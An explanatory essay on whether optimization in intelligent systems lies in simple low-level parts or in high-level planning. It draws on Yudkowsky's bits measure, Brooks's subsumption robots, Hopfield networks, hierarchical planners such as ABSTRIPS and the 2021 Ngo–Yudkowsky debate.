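# Where optimization happens in intelligent systems: low-level parts or high-level planning

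## The question and the terms it depends on

Optimization means steering events toward outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Animals, people and some computer programs do this. Researchers in neuroscience, artificial intelligence and AI safety disagree about which part of an intelligent system does the optimizing, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

A person has forty minutes to cross a city and catch a train. She plans a route that uses two subway lines. As she walks, reflexes correct a stumble before she has time to think about it. Billions of her neurons fire or stay silent according to the signals that reach them, and no single neuron represents the station. Natural selection shaped human legs and nerves, and years of practice taught her to walk and to find her way around this city. She reaches the platform with two minutes to spare. Which of these processes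 did the optimizing?

The route plan is an obvious candidate for where optimization happens. Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, scanned people's brains during a journey-planning task and found that participants worked with lines and line changes, which make a much shorter plan than a list of stations. Activity in two regions toward the front of the brain, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex, scaled with how demanding that plan was to represent. London taxi drivers work with a far larger map, of more than 26,000 streets. According to Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, the drivers decide early in planning what to do at certain priority points, and the complexity of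 the paths predicts which points come first.

The legs adjust toward a criterion too. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, found that walkers converge on a new energy-saving gait within minutes, even when the saving is small. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, found that walkers on a treadmill usually don't start adjusting until they have experienced how energy use has changed, which experimenters can arrange by prescribing unfamiliar gaits or telling people to explore. In familiar settings, people already prefer the gait that uses the least energy. So even for a trip to the station, it is too simple to say that the plan does the optimizing and the legs only carry it out. A better answer needs a definition of optimization and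 a way to count it.

### Optimization and its measure in bits

Optimization is a process that makes outcomes ranking high on some criterion more likely than they would otherwise be. The definition calls for a ranking of outcomes and for a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned the two into a number. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Minus the base-two logarithm of that fraction is the optimization power, in bits:

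$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranking at least as high as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose the traveller's forty minutes could end in 1,024 equally likely ways, and only the best of them puts her on the platform in time. Reaching that outcome takes −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If four of the outcomes put her there in time and she values them equally, the fraction is 4/1,024 and the figure drops to 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are good enough. The worst outcome scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good. Outcomes drawn at random from a long list average about 1.4 bits, so a low score on one occasion is weak evidence that anything was steering the outcome.

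Outcomes are seldom equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one achieved under a default distribution. This distribution describes what to expect if the system does nothing or takes some default action. When an action's results are uncertain, the essay averages the bits over the possible outcomes.

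The number of bits therefore depends heavily on the default. If the default is a traveller who wanders at random, arriving on time may be a one-in-1,024 event, which is 10 bits. The same arrival is only 2 bits if the default traveller follows the commuters and reaches the right platform a quarter of the time. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem, and gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This is a good objection to any absolute number of bits, but a weaker one to comparisons that use the same default.

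The ranking shows the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than another, so a near miss and a disaster can be adjacent on the list. The same essay tried to fix this by measuring how much better each outcome is than the worst one. This failed because anyone can make the score as low as they like by adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible but has zero probability.

The measure also depends on whose ranking is used. After thirty coin flips, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly the string that came up. Yudkowsky replies that ascribing a goal has to improve prediction. Stating what the system wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens, and no better description should be available that leaves optimization out. He also grants that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as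 a standard to compare against. The formula gives one figure for the arrival as a whole, so dividing it into, say, six bits for the route and four for the legs takes further assumptions.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition on robustness instead of improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example. A ball with a robot that would lift it over a barrier is a stronger one, because the ball would still reach the bottom after more kinds of disturbance.

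Flint also warns that "which part does the optimizing?" may have no answer. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the optimizer and the vase is the thing it acts on. But a tree keeps growing upward after it loses a piece of bark, and in his view it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree is responsible. The traveller looks more divisible than the tree, because it is at least plausible that different mechanisms compensate when someone bumps her ankle and when someone closes her subway line.

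*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines optimization more narrowly, using both "optimization" and "search" to mean an algorithm that does significant computational work to find an object scoring highly on some objective. That definition may be more useful to an engineer, but it would decide much of the dispute in advance by excluding any reflex that computes almost nothing, while the broad definition leaves the question open.

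### Planning, search, policy and outer loop

Search means generating candidate solutions and scoring them, as a chess program does with moves. Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing the consequences of several candidates before acting. The predictions require what control engineers call a forward model. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, describe it as a model that predicts the future state of the body and its surroundings from the present state and a real or imagined action. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (2026) similarly describes mental planning as repeatedly selecting a response and predicting its outcome before carrying it out. The traveller plans if she considers the bus, pictures it stuck in traffic, and takes the subway.

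A program can search without planning. For example, it can look for the square root of two by trying numbers and keeping the one whose square is closest to two. The program generates and scores candidates, which makes this a search, but the candidates are numbers rather than actions, so it has no consequences to predict.

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, used without comparing alternatives at the moment of action. (Merel and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any controller that turns observations into commands.) On her two-hundredth commute, the traveller may turn left at the bakery out of habit. An onlooker could not distinguish this turn from one she had worked out over breakfast. But when circumstances change, for example because her line closes, a planner can compare the remaining routes, while a policy has a good response only if earlier learning covered closures.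 Researchers use "direct optimization" for computing an answer when the case arises and "amortized optimization" for relying on a mapping learned in advance.

An outer loop is the slow process, such as training or natural selection, that produces the policy by shaping the system that then acts. Demski and Garrabrant call this outer process a base optimizer, and they call its product a mesa-optimizer if the product also optimizes. Their natural example is evolution, which can be treated as maximizing reproductive fitness. It produced intelligent organisms whose drives correlate with fitness but include many other things.

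An outer loop does not have to plan. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, stresses that evolution has no foresight and produces complex structures only when each addition brings an immediate advantage. Natural selection keeps the variants that reproduce, without a model of what they will lead to. Even when engineers plan a machine's training, the training procedure itself may work by small, blind improvements.

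### Three meanings of "level"

When people ask at which level a brain or a program optimizes, "level" may mean a level of description, a rank in a control hierarchy, or a timescale. Each meaning raises a different question.

Levels of description are finer and coarser accounts of the same process. Yudkowsky's 2002 essay gives the example of a processor adding two numbers, which can be described coarsely as two integers producing a third, or more finely as two rows of 32 bits combining under rules that govern only local interactions between bits. The processor adds integers even though no single bit does. Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues (2012), in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*, make a related point about getting a glass of milk. The errand consists of walking to the fridge, opening the door, grasping the carton and so on. It cannot cause those acts, because nothing causes its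 own parts.

One scientist might say that the traveller's neurons follow local rules and that none of them compares routes, while another says that the traveller compared routes. Both can be right, since a planner may consist of neurons that do not plan. Asking whether the neurons or the thought they make up did the optimizing wrongly treats two descriptions of the same event as rivals. The higher-level description remains useful even when we have the lower-level one. As Yudkowsky argues, useful properties of a higher level do not all emerge automatically from the behaviour of the level below, and in living things selection also had to work on how the parts were arranged.

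The two scientists could still disagree about whether her neurons, taken together, compared routes or followed a habit. Single neurons do not plan in either case, so the scientists would have to look at how the system controls its behaviour to find out.

In a control hierarchy, the levels are separate parts, and a higher part directs or adjusts a lower one. Merel and colleagues describe a minimal version with two controllers. The lower controller receives signals about the body's position and movement and issues motor commands. The upper controller also receives vision and information about the task, and it modulates the lower one. In many such systems, the lower controller can produce some behaviour without input from the upper one. Because the parts are separate, an experimenter can remove one and measure how much worse the system does, and two people can make different predictions about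 the result. If the traveller's walking controller gets her across uneven paving without instructions from the planner, that success is due to the walking controller.

Ranking the parts of a system is harder than box-and-arrow diagrams suggest. Uithol and colleagues point out that feedback runs upward as well as downward, so influence alone cannot determine which part belongs on top. Neighbouring acts also affect one another. Someone saying "tulip", for instance, rounds their lips before the "t" to prepare for the "u". Uithol and colleagues propose ordering the levels by duration, with stable, goal-related representations at the top and short-lived details of movement at the bottom. For example, the aim of catching a train can last forty minutes, while a single step lasts well under a second.

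Timescale can also mean the division between training and acting, which differs from Uithol's ordering. The aim and the step both belong to the trip, whereas evolution and most of the traveller's practice came before it. The question is how much of the narrowing from 1,024 outcomes to one happened during the trip, and how much had happened before she left home. Yudkowsky draws this contrast for Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. The programmers and the program both did real optimizing, the programmers once and the program separately in each game. Evidence can help resolve a disagreement between someone who credits the programmers and someone who credits the program's search, provided they first agree on a baseline.

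Real disagreement, then, concerns ranks in a control hierarchy and the division between training and acting. Researchers have given four main answers:

- Intelligence comes from simple parts that follow local rules and optimize nothing, and good outcomes result from the way those parts interact.
- Planning does most of the optimizing, and the parts beneath it carry out what the planner selects.
- Learning or evolution did most of the optimizing beforehand, and the system that acts largely applies the results.
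- Every level optimizes, each by a criterion of its own.

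## The view that intelligence comes from parts that optimize nothing

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated creature. His example was an ant taking a crooked path home across a beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home lies but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each one as it gets there, climbing a steep ridge of sand at an angle or going around a pebble. The bends in its path come from the shape of the beach. Simon thought that a machine of the same size, with a few rules for climbing slopes and getting around barriers, would behave in much the same way.

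Simon then made the same claim about people, but he limited it to thinking and counted a person's memory as part of the environment. Treating memory this way weakens the claim considerably, since a taxi driver then counts as simple only because the map of London he has memorized is not considered part of him. Simon's ant also has a destination. The example is therefore good evidence that an intricate path doesn't require an intricate plan, but weak evidence that nothing in the ant optimizes.

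### Minds built from mindless parts

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, proposes in the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he calls agents, "each mindless by itself". His main example, in the chapter *The World of Blocks*, is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder is in charge of making towers, but it only switches on other agents, including Add, which in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. According to the chapter *Hierarchies*, Builder carries out fixed steps until an agent called End signals that the tower is finished. It does not plan its work and has no way of handling accidents.

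An outside observer would think that Minsky's Builder knows how to make towers, but it contains only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky concludes that listing what each agent does can't explain the skill, because the skill also depends on how the agents connect.

Minsky insisted on mindless agents because, he warns, a theory of intelligence with an intelligent agent inside would repeat the trick of a famous chess-playing "machine" that had a person hidden inside it. Edgar Allan Poe wrote an exposé of that machine. Whenever an agent has to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of agents that do simpler things.

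The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the general form of this argument. Suppose we explain how people recognize faces by saying that something in the brain looks at the incoming image and recognizes it. That inner recognizer needs the ability we set out to explain, so it needs a recognizer of its own, and the explanation never ends. It can end only if, at each step, we explain the ability in terms of parts less capable than the whole, until a simple machine could do each part's job.

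Dennett's argument about regress is convincing, but it is about levels of description. A planner can consist of parts that do not plan, so someone who thinks that planning does most of the optimizing can accept the whole argument.

### Brooks's robots: avoid, wander, explore

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's work is harder to reconcile with the planning view, because it concerns levels in a control hierarchy. In the mid-1980s, most mobile robots used sensor data to build a model of the world, used the model to plan what to do, and then carried out the plan. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) proposed a different design, which Brooks called a subsumption architecture. He built a complete robot that could do one simple thing, debugged it, and then added layers on top without altering what was already there. Each layer consists of small modules that pass messages along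 wires, with no shared memory and no central controller.

The bottom layer avoids obstacles. A ring of twelve sonar sensors detects nearby objects. One module treats every object as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. If the combined push is strong enough, a module called Runaway commands the robot to move in that direction. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead, whether or not the robot is moving. With only this layer, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something came near, and two people could herd it through doorways.

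The next layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, one module picks a new heading. Another module, called Avoid, adds this heading to the push away from obstacles that it gets from the bottom layer. The result usually points in roughly the right direction while steering clear of obvious obstacles.

Both layers now produce commands for the motors, and the higher layer's command takes priority through a mechanism Brooks calls suppression. The wire from Avoid ends on the wire that carries Runaway's commands. When a message arrives from Avoid, it blocks Runaway's messages for a fixed time and takes their place. No module compares the two commands. Runaway keeps producing commands, and they get through again once Avoid stops sending messages. Collide can still stop the robot at any time.

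The third layer, which handles exploration, stops the wandering when the robot has been idle for a few seconds and looks for a corridor of free space. In the tests it usually picked the most distant point in the room. A module called Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid, which suppress the random ones. Because Avoid may bend those headings around an obstacle, Pathplan tracks how far the wheels have carried the robot and sends corrections until it is close to the goal. When people stepped in front of the robot, it took a detour and still reached the goal.

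Pathplan keeps reducing the distance to a single goal. The 1986 paper calls it a "planner", but it doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it doesn't predict the results of several possible actions and compare them. The module that looks for corridors does perform a small search, since it discards poor candidates. Brooks also expected in 1986 that some later layers would involve planning, since his list of future layers included planning routes and making plans that change the world.

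Four years later, Brooks took a more radical position in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that a robot has little need for an internal model because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail. The robot only has to sense the world often enough and in the right way. He described a family of robots whose apparently goal-directed behaviour came from the interaction of simpler behaviours that were not directed at any goal.

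Brooks also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He considered another reading, that symbols were the crucial invention because progress sped up so much once they existed, but rejected it because robots built around symbols performed worse than his. The dates alone don't support one reading over the other, because how long something took to evolve is only a rough guide to how difficult it is.

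### A network that settles without knowing where

The clearest example of good results from simple parts is mathematical. A Hopfield network, which takes its name from the physicist John Hopfield, consists of units that can each be +1 or −1. A number called a weight connects each pair of units, and it is the same in both directions. A positive weight favours units that agree and a negative weight favours units that differ. The energy of a network with three units is

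$$E = -(w_{12}s_1s_2 + w_{13}s_1s_3 + w_{23}s_2s_3)$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the states of the units. Low energy means that the units mostly fit the weights.

Each unit follows one rule. It multiplies the state of every other unit by the weight connecting them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, its state doesn't change. Only one unit updates at a time.

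Let the weights be $w_{12} = 2$, $w_{13} = -1$ and $w_{23} = 1$, and start the units at (+1, −1, +1). The energy is

$$E = -(2 \times (-1) + (-1) \times 1 + 1 \times (-1)) = -(-4) = 4$$

Now update unit 2. Its weighted input is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so it changes from −1 to +1. All three units are now +1, and the energy is

$$E = -(2 - 1 + 1) = -2$$

The network stays there. Unit 1 has an input of 2 − 1 = 1, so it remains at +1. Unit 2 still has an input of 3. Unit 3 has an input of −1 + 1 = 0, so it doesn't change either.

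An update would not raise the energy with other numbers either. Let $h$ be the weighted input to a unit and $s$ its state. The energy terms that involve this unit add up to $-s \times h$. When the unit takes the sign of $h$, those terms become $-|h|$, the lowest they can be while the other units stay fixed. The update therefore lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged. For unit 2, the terms went from +3 to −3, which accounts for the whole drop of 6.

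Three units have eight possible settings. Four of them have an energy of −2, two have an energy of 0, and two have an energy of 4. The network started in one of the two worst settings and ended in one of the four best. If all eight are equally likely by default, half of the outcomes rank at least as high as the one it reached, so the optimization power is −log₂(4/8) = 1 bit, which is very little. A larger network can have much more optimization power because it can have a vast number of settings, of which only a tiny fraction have low energy. Networks of this kind can find good routes for a travelling salesman, though not always the best ones.

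No unit represents E. Unit 2 has no information about the weight between units 1 and 3, so it couldn't calculate E even if it had the machinery. Brooks's robot worked in a similar way. He noted in his 1986 paper that adding the pushes to the desired heading gives the direction of a minimum-energy path, although no module computes the path.

The network and the robot can also get stuck in similar ways. A larger Hopfield network can settle in a state that no single update improves, even though a much better state exists. Brooks's robot sometimes chose a goal on the far side of a wall because of a sonar error. It drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. It got away only because the exploring layer detected that the robot was idle and started looking for another corridor.

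### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers set out the case in exactly this form, but together they suggest the following argument:

1. Any explanation of intelligence has to end in parts that are not intelligent.
2. A part that applies a fixed rule to its own inputs, without representing the overall result or comparing ways of reaching it, optimizes nothing.
3. Many such parts together can reliably reach outcomes that rank high on some criterion.
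4. Brains work this way throughout, and no larger part of a brain compares possible actions and chooses between them.

If all four are true, then the intelligence of animals and people comes from parts that optimize nothing.

Premise 1, the regress argument, is sound. The Hopfield network proves premise 3 for a small case, and Brooks's robots support it for getting around a room. Premise 4 is much weaker because it is a claim about how brains work, which neither a regress argument nor a robot can establish. The brain scans of people planning subway journeys give some reason to doubt it.

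Minsky would not have accepted premise 4 either. In the chapter *Difference-Engines*, he adds to his society a kind of machine that contains a description of a desired situation and has subagents that respond to differences between that description and the present situation. He took the idea from Allen Newell, C. J. Shaw and Simon, who studied such machines in the late 1950s. So Minsky and Simon, two of the people whose examples best support this view, also believed in machinery that works toward an explicit goal.

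Without premise 4, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion that some intelligent behaviour needs no planner. Two objections apply even to this conclusion.

Someone or something selected the rules and the weights. A network finds short routes for a travelling salesman only if an engineer has chosen weights that give short routes low energy. Brooks also did much of this selection. He writes that useful behaviour often emerges from careful design of the simple behaviours and their interactions, and that nothing guarantees it in advance.

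In the Hopfield example, the designer had to get the timing of the updates right as well as the weights. If all three units update at once, with the same weights and starting point, their inputs are −3, 3 and −2, so the new state is (−1, +1, −1), which also has an energy of 4. The next update turns all three back again. The network then switches forever between its two highest-energy states, although every unit follows the same rule as before.

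A defender can reply that the engineer only chose weights that express the problem, and the network found the solution by itself. In living things, evolution did the selecting, and evolution isn't an intelligent part. This reply holds for what happens while the system is acting, but it doesn't account for all the optimization, because training or evolution may have done a large share of it beforehand.

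The other objection is to premise 2, because a unit that lowers E may itself count as an optimizer. When unit 2 updated, it could take a state that contributed +3 to the energy or one that contributed −3, and its rule put it in the lower-energy state. On the broad definition, this was optimization, however little calculation it took. Some theorists treat individual neurons as small controllers for much the same reason.

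Minsky's chapter *Intentions* contains a possible reply. He asks whether Builder really has a goal, and compares it to a rolling ball. He argues that something with a goal has to persist and also contain an image or description of the state it is trying to reach. Neither Builder nor the ball contains one, and unit 2 doesn't either.

This shows only that the unit has no goal. It could still optimize, because a system can optimize according to a ranking that it doesn't store. Demski and Garrabrant's narrower definition would make premise 2 true of a unit that only adds two numbers, but only because of how it defines optimization.

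A better way to rescue it is to have premise 2 say that no part optimizes the criterion by which we judge the whole. When all three units updated at once, each moved to the state that would have lowered the energy if the others had held still, but the network as a whole made no progress. So whatever a unit optimizes, it isn't the network's energy. The energy falls because the weights are equal in both directions and the units take turns, which are both facts about the arrangement. This is a smaller claim than the one this view began with, but it is true of the network and fits Minsky's point that a skill depends on how the agents connect.

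### How far the robots got

If simple behaviours were enough for general intelligence, Brooks's robots should have kept improving as he and his colleagues added layers, and at first they did. Brooks describes two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, that could avoid obstacles, wander and follow moving objects. Their control program fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground without any central model of its body. Different parts of its network controlled the separate motors on each leg.

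Herbert was the most ambitious. It wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviour modules sent each other no messages. A laser system lined the robot up with a can, and the arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would take it.

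Another robot, Toto, could use maps. Each landmark it found got its own small process, linked to the processes for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from the goal along those links and guided the robot from place to place. Toto had no separate planner, and no part of it stored a complete route. But the network did some of a planner's work. It represented places that the robot had not yet reached and used them to select where to go next, which comes close to look-ahead.

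Progress then slowed. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, agrees that the early robots were a dramatic success, and recalls them moving quickly around the lab while robots with older designs were still computing their plans. But he found no record of Herbert ever completing a whole can retrieval without a mistake, and says that no robot with a pure subsumption architecture had since matched its abilities. Gat had developed a rival architecture, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he concedes that Herbert's task was harder than those of the more reliable robots he compares it with.

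His explanation is that subsumption had no good way of managing complexity. He quotes a critique by Hartley, who had worked with the architecture and found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour could mean redesigning the whole controller, which undercuts Brooks's promise that one could add layers and leave the old ones alone. Hartley also found that similar situations could call for different actions depending on the context, so sensing the world was not always enough to choose an action. Brooks himself had listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

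Part of the trouble was a lack of memory. Sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off at an angle, and a robot that relies only on its current readings may drive into it. Gat points out that the robot would do better to remember that there was a wall a moment ago. Another difficulty was changing the task. Tooth, a small robot from 1989, also had layers, though its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. It picked up foam cups and carried them to a light over many dozens of trials without failing, but someone had to rewrite its program to give it a different job.

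Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at similar solutions more or less independently. They kept the fast reactive behaviours and added two components. A sequencer chooses which behaviours to run and keeps track of what has happened so far. A slower component, which Gat calls the deliberator, predicts and plans. In Gat's own system, the sequencer controlled the deliberator.

Murphy (2019), in *Architectures for Autonomy*, a set of slides that accompanies her robotics textbook, dates the field's focus on behaviour-based robots to 1986–1996 and gives the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Aibo robot dog as examples of what the approach can do. She also describes two typical failures. A robot can behave like a fly at a window, pushing at an obstacle it could easily go around. And if one behaviour steers left around an obstacle while another steers right, the average of the two can take the robot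 straight into it. According to Murphy, the field converged on robots that make a plan and then switch on the reactive behaviours for each step.

Stanley, the driverless car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge in 2005, also combined subsumption with deliberative planning. It had about 30 modules running independently in six layers, according to lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016). The history of these robots suggests that hand-written reactive behaviours aren't enough for complicated and changing tasks. It doesn't show that the planner did most of the optimizing in the robots that had one, since engineers kept the reactive layers as well.

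## The view that optimization is concentrated in planning

Engineers who added planners to their reactive robots around 1990 were returning to an older idea. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, argued that plans organize behaviour, and defined a plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism carries out a series of operations. Many psychologists at the time explained behaviour as chains of reflexes. Miller and his colleagues replaced the reflex with a loop called a TOTE unit, short for test, operate, test, exit. Someone hammering a nail tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it isn't, tests again, and stops when it is. Striking is itself a smaller loop of lifting the hammer and bringing it down.

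Hammering in this way isn't yet planning, because the loop has no step that predicts the results of two different strokes and picks the better one. The book makes a good case that behaviour has a control hierarchy with goals at the top (a "level" here is a rank in such a hierarchy), but a weaker case that optimization comes from comparing alternatives.

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote with C. J. Shaw in the late 1950s, came closer. The program, which was the model for Minsky's difference-engines, compared the present situation with the desired one and looked up an operation that reduced that kind of difference. If the operation had a requirement that the situation didn't meet, meeting it became a subgoal. A traveller who reasoned this way would note that the station is far away and the subway covers distance, but the subway requires a ticket and a ticket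 requires money, so she would head for a cash machine. The program tried operations on a description of the problem and backed up when a sequence of them failed, so it could find mistakes before anything happened in the world. It did this on puzzles and logic proofs, where the programmers could supply a perfect model by writing down the rules.

### What a planner does, step by step

Suppose the traveller has forty minutes to catch her train and reads that her usual subway line has closed.

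1. She has a model of the city. In it, the bus takes 30 minutes when traffic is light and 50 when it is heavy, and each happens about half the time. Another subway route takes 35 minutes and breaks down one day in ten. Walking takes 90 minutes.
2. She generates candidates. The bus, the other subway route and walking come to mind.
3. She predicts the outcome of each. The bus gets her there in time on half of such days, the subway on nine days out of ten, and walking never does.
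4. She scores the outcomes by the chance of catching the train, which gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0. If she also cared about crowds, the same predictions could get different scores.
5. She chooses the subway.
6. She takes the first step of the plan and looks again. On the platform, three minutes later, a sign announces a fifteen-minute wait. The subway would now take 47 of her remaining 37 minutes. She updates the model, goes through the steps again from where she is, and runs for the bus.

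An error at any of these steps affects the later ones. If she believes the closed line is open, careful scoring won't help her.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed building a whole AI system around this loop in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta AI describes his design as six modules. One module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module assigns each state a number, which LeCun thinks of as discomfort. An actor looks for good sequences of actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

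In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) describes two ways the system can act. In Mode-1, a policy goes straight from the perceived state to an action. In Mode-2, the system plans. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it. According to lecture notes from Rose-Hulman (2024), the actor looks for the sequence with the lowest estimated future cost and outputs only its first action.

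LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost. The actor can therefore start with a mediocre sequence of actions and keep adjusting it to lower that cost, without needing a list of candidate sequences. It still compares alternatives before acting, but each one is a slight revision of the last.

The architecture is a design, so it isn't evidence that brains or successful machines work this way. Its Mode-1 also produces a good deal of behaviour without planning at the time of action.

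### How two places can replace a trillion sequences

Planning has an obvious weakness because the number of candidate plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a trip takes 12 steps and each step offers 10 options, there are 10¹² possible sequences. A computer that checks a million of them per second would need about eleven and a half days, which is too long if the traveler has to leave in forty minutes.

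Now suppose that a higher level supplies the right three subgoals, four steps apart. The traveller should be at the interchange after step 4, at the bridge after step 8, and on the platform after step 12. The lower level only has to find a way from each point to the next:

$$10^4 + 10^4 + 10^4 = 3 \times 10^4$$

The same computer finishes in three hundredths of a second.

The last subgoal is the destination, so the higher level contributed two places. The lower level did nearly all the computing, since it went through 30,000 sequences. But without the two places, there would have been 10¹² sequences to search, about 33 million times as many. If only one of those reaches the platform in time, a search that tried 30,000 at random would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of finding it. This is the best argument for giving high-level planning most of the credit, and it shows that the amount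 of computing a level does is a poor guide to how much it matters.

The argument still holds if the higher level can only narrow the intermediate places down to a few candidates. Suppose it narrows them to ten places after step 4 and ten others after step 8. The lower level then searches 10⁴ sequences from the start, 10⁴ from each of the first ten places, and 10⁴ from each of the second ten. That is 210,000 sequences in total, still nearly five million times fewer than 10¹².

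The figure of 10¹² is less secure because it assumes a wasteful search. Many sequences lead to the same street corner, and a more efficient program keeps only one way of reaching each corner at each step. If the city has 1,000 corners, this program makes at most 12 × 1,000 × 10 = 120,000 one-step predictions without any subgoals. The search with subgoals also takes up to 120,000 predictions if it tries its 30,000 four-step sequences one at a time. In a small world, a one-level search that keeps one route per corner can therefore do as well as a hierarchy, and subgoals matter most when there are too many situations to list.

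Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS, described in his 1974 paper *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, found subgoals by leaving out details. It was a modified version of STRIPS, a planner for a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Every action in STRIPS had preconditions. For example, the robot could push a box through a doorway only if the doorway connected the two rooms, the door was open, and the robot was next to the box.

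ABSTRIPS gave each precondition a number for how critical it was. The highest numbers went to facts that no action could change, such as which rooms a doorway connects. A precondition that the robot could usually bring about with a short plan, such as standing next to a box, got a low number. The program first made a rough plan that considered only the most critical preconditions. It then added the next most critical ones, inserted whatever steps they required, and repeated this until it had considered every precondition. Each step of the rough plan served as a subgoal for the next round. Sacerdoti reported that this greatly increased the program's problem-solving power. The same search procedure ran at every level, and the higher levels differed only in using a less detailed description of the world.

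The effect of a wrong subgoal depends on how it is wrong. If the traveller can't reach the bridge in four steps from the interchange, the lower search tries all 10,000 sequences and fails, so the higher level has to pick another place. ABSTRIPS also returned to the higher level to look for a different rough plan when it couldn't fill in the details. If most rough plans fail in this way, the planner has to search on both levels and saves little computation.

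A subgoal that is reachable but bad does more damage than an unreachable one, because no failure exposes it. The traveller reaches the interchange on schedule and only then faces a second leg of nine steps. *Searching in a Hierarchy of Abstractions*, a page of the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, says that such a search typically can't guarantee the best solution, because it considers only some of the ways to divide up the problem. It also says that useful abstractions are hard to recognize. Recognizing them is much of the work of solving the problem, and in ABSTRIPS the people who described the robot's world did part of it.

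### Ngo and Yudkowsky on deep and shallow patterns

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI system could become very good at science without also becoming good at pursuing goals in the world. Ngo thought it might. Yudkowsky was doubtful because he thought both abilities draw on the same "deep" patterns of problem-solving. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and needs no training on blue ones, because the skill is nearly the same. One deep pattern he described was searching for inputs whose results score highly. He contrasted it with the enormous number of shallow patterns he believed GPT-3, then a leading language model, had memorized.

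Ngo had suggested that a mind might naturally work by rules. Yudkowsky replied that a simple goal requires complicated behaviour when the world is complicated. An official who observes the situation and searches for a good action can work from a short statement of the goal. A rule book that did equally well would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", since thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a billion situations. The argument is strong against a rule book that lists its cases one by one, but weaker against a policy that generalizes, since a trained network doesn't store a separate rule for each situation.

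Yudkowsky thought some optimization also happens outside planning. Ngo asked whether a cat's pursuit of goals happens between the part of its brain that recognizes a mouse and the part that moves its limbs. Yudkowsky answered that bits and pieces of that pursuit are all over the cat. Evolution built those pieces, and each success or failure at catching a mouse adjusts them, so they work toward the same end even though many of them aren't searching at the time. He said that people do more explicit searching, and that this is partly why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

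Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, summed up one of Yudkowsky's points as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". Consequentialism here means selecting actions by their results. A plan that reliably forces events into a narrow range has to include ways of dealing with obstacles, whatever produced it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a time machine that outputs successful actions without thinking. If he is right, we can infer what a powerful plan must be like, but not that a planner wrote it, so the planning view also needs the rule-book argument.

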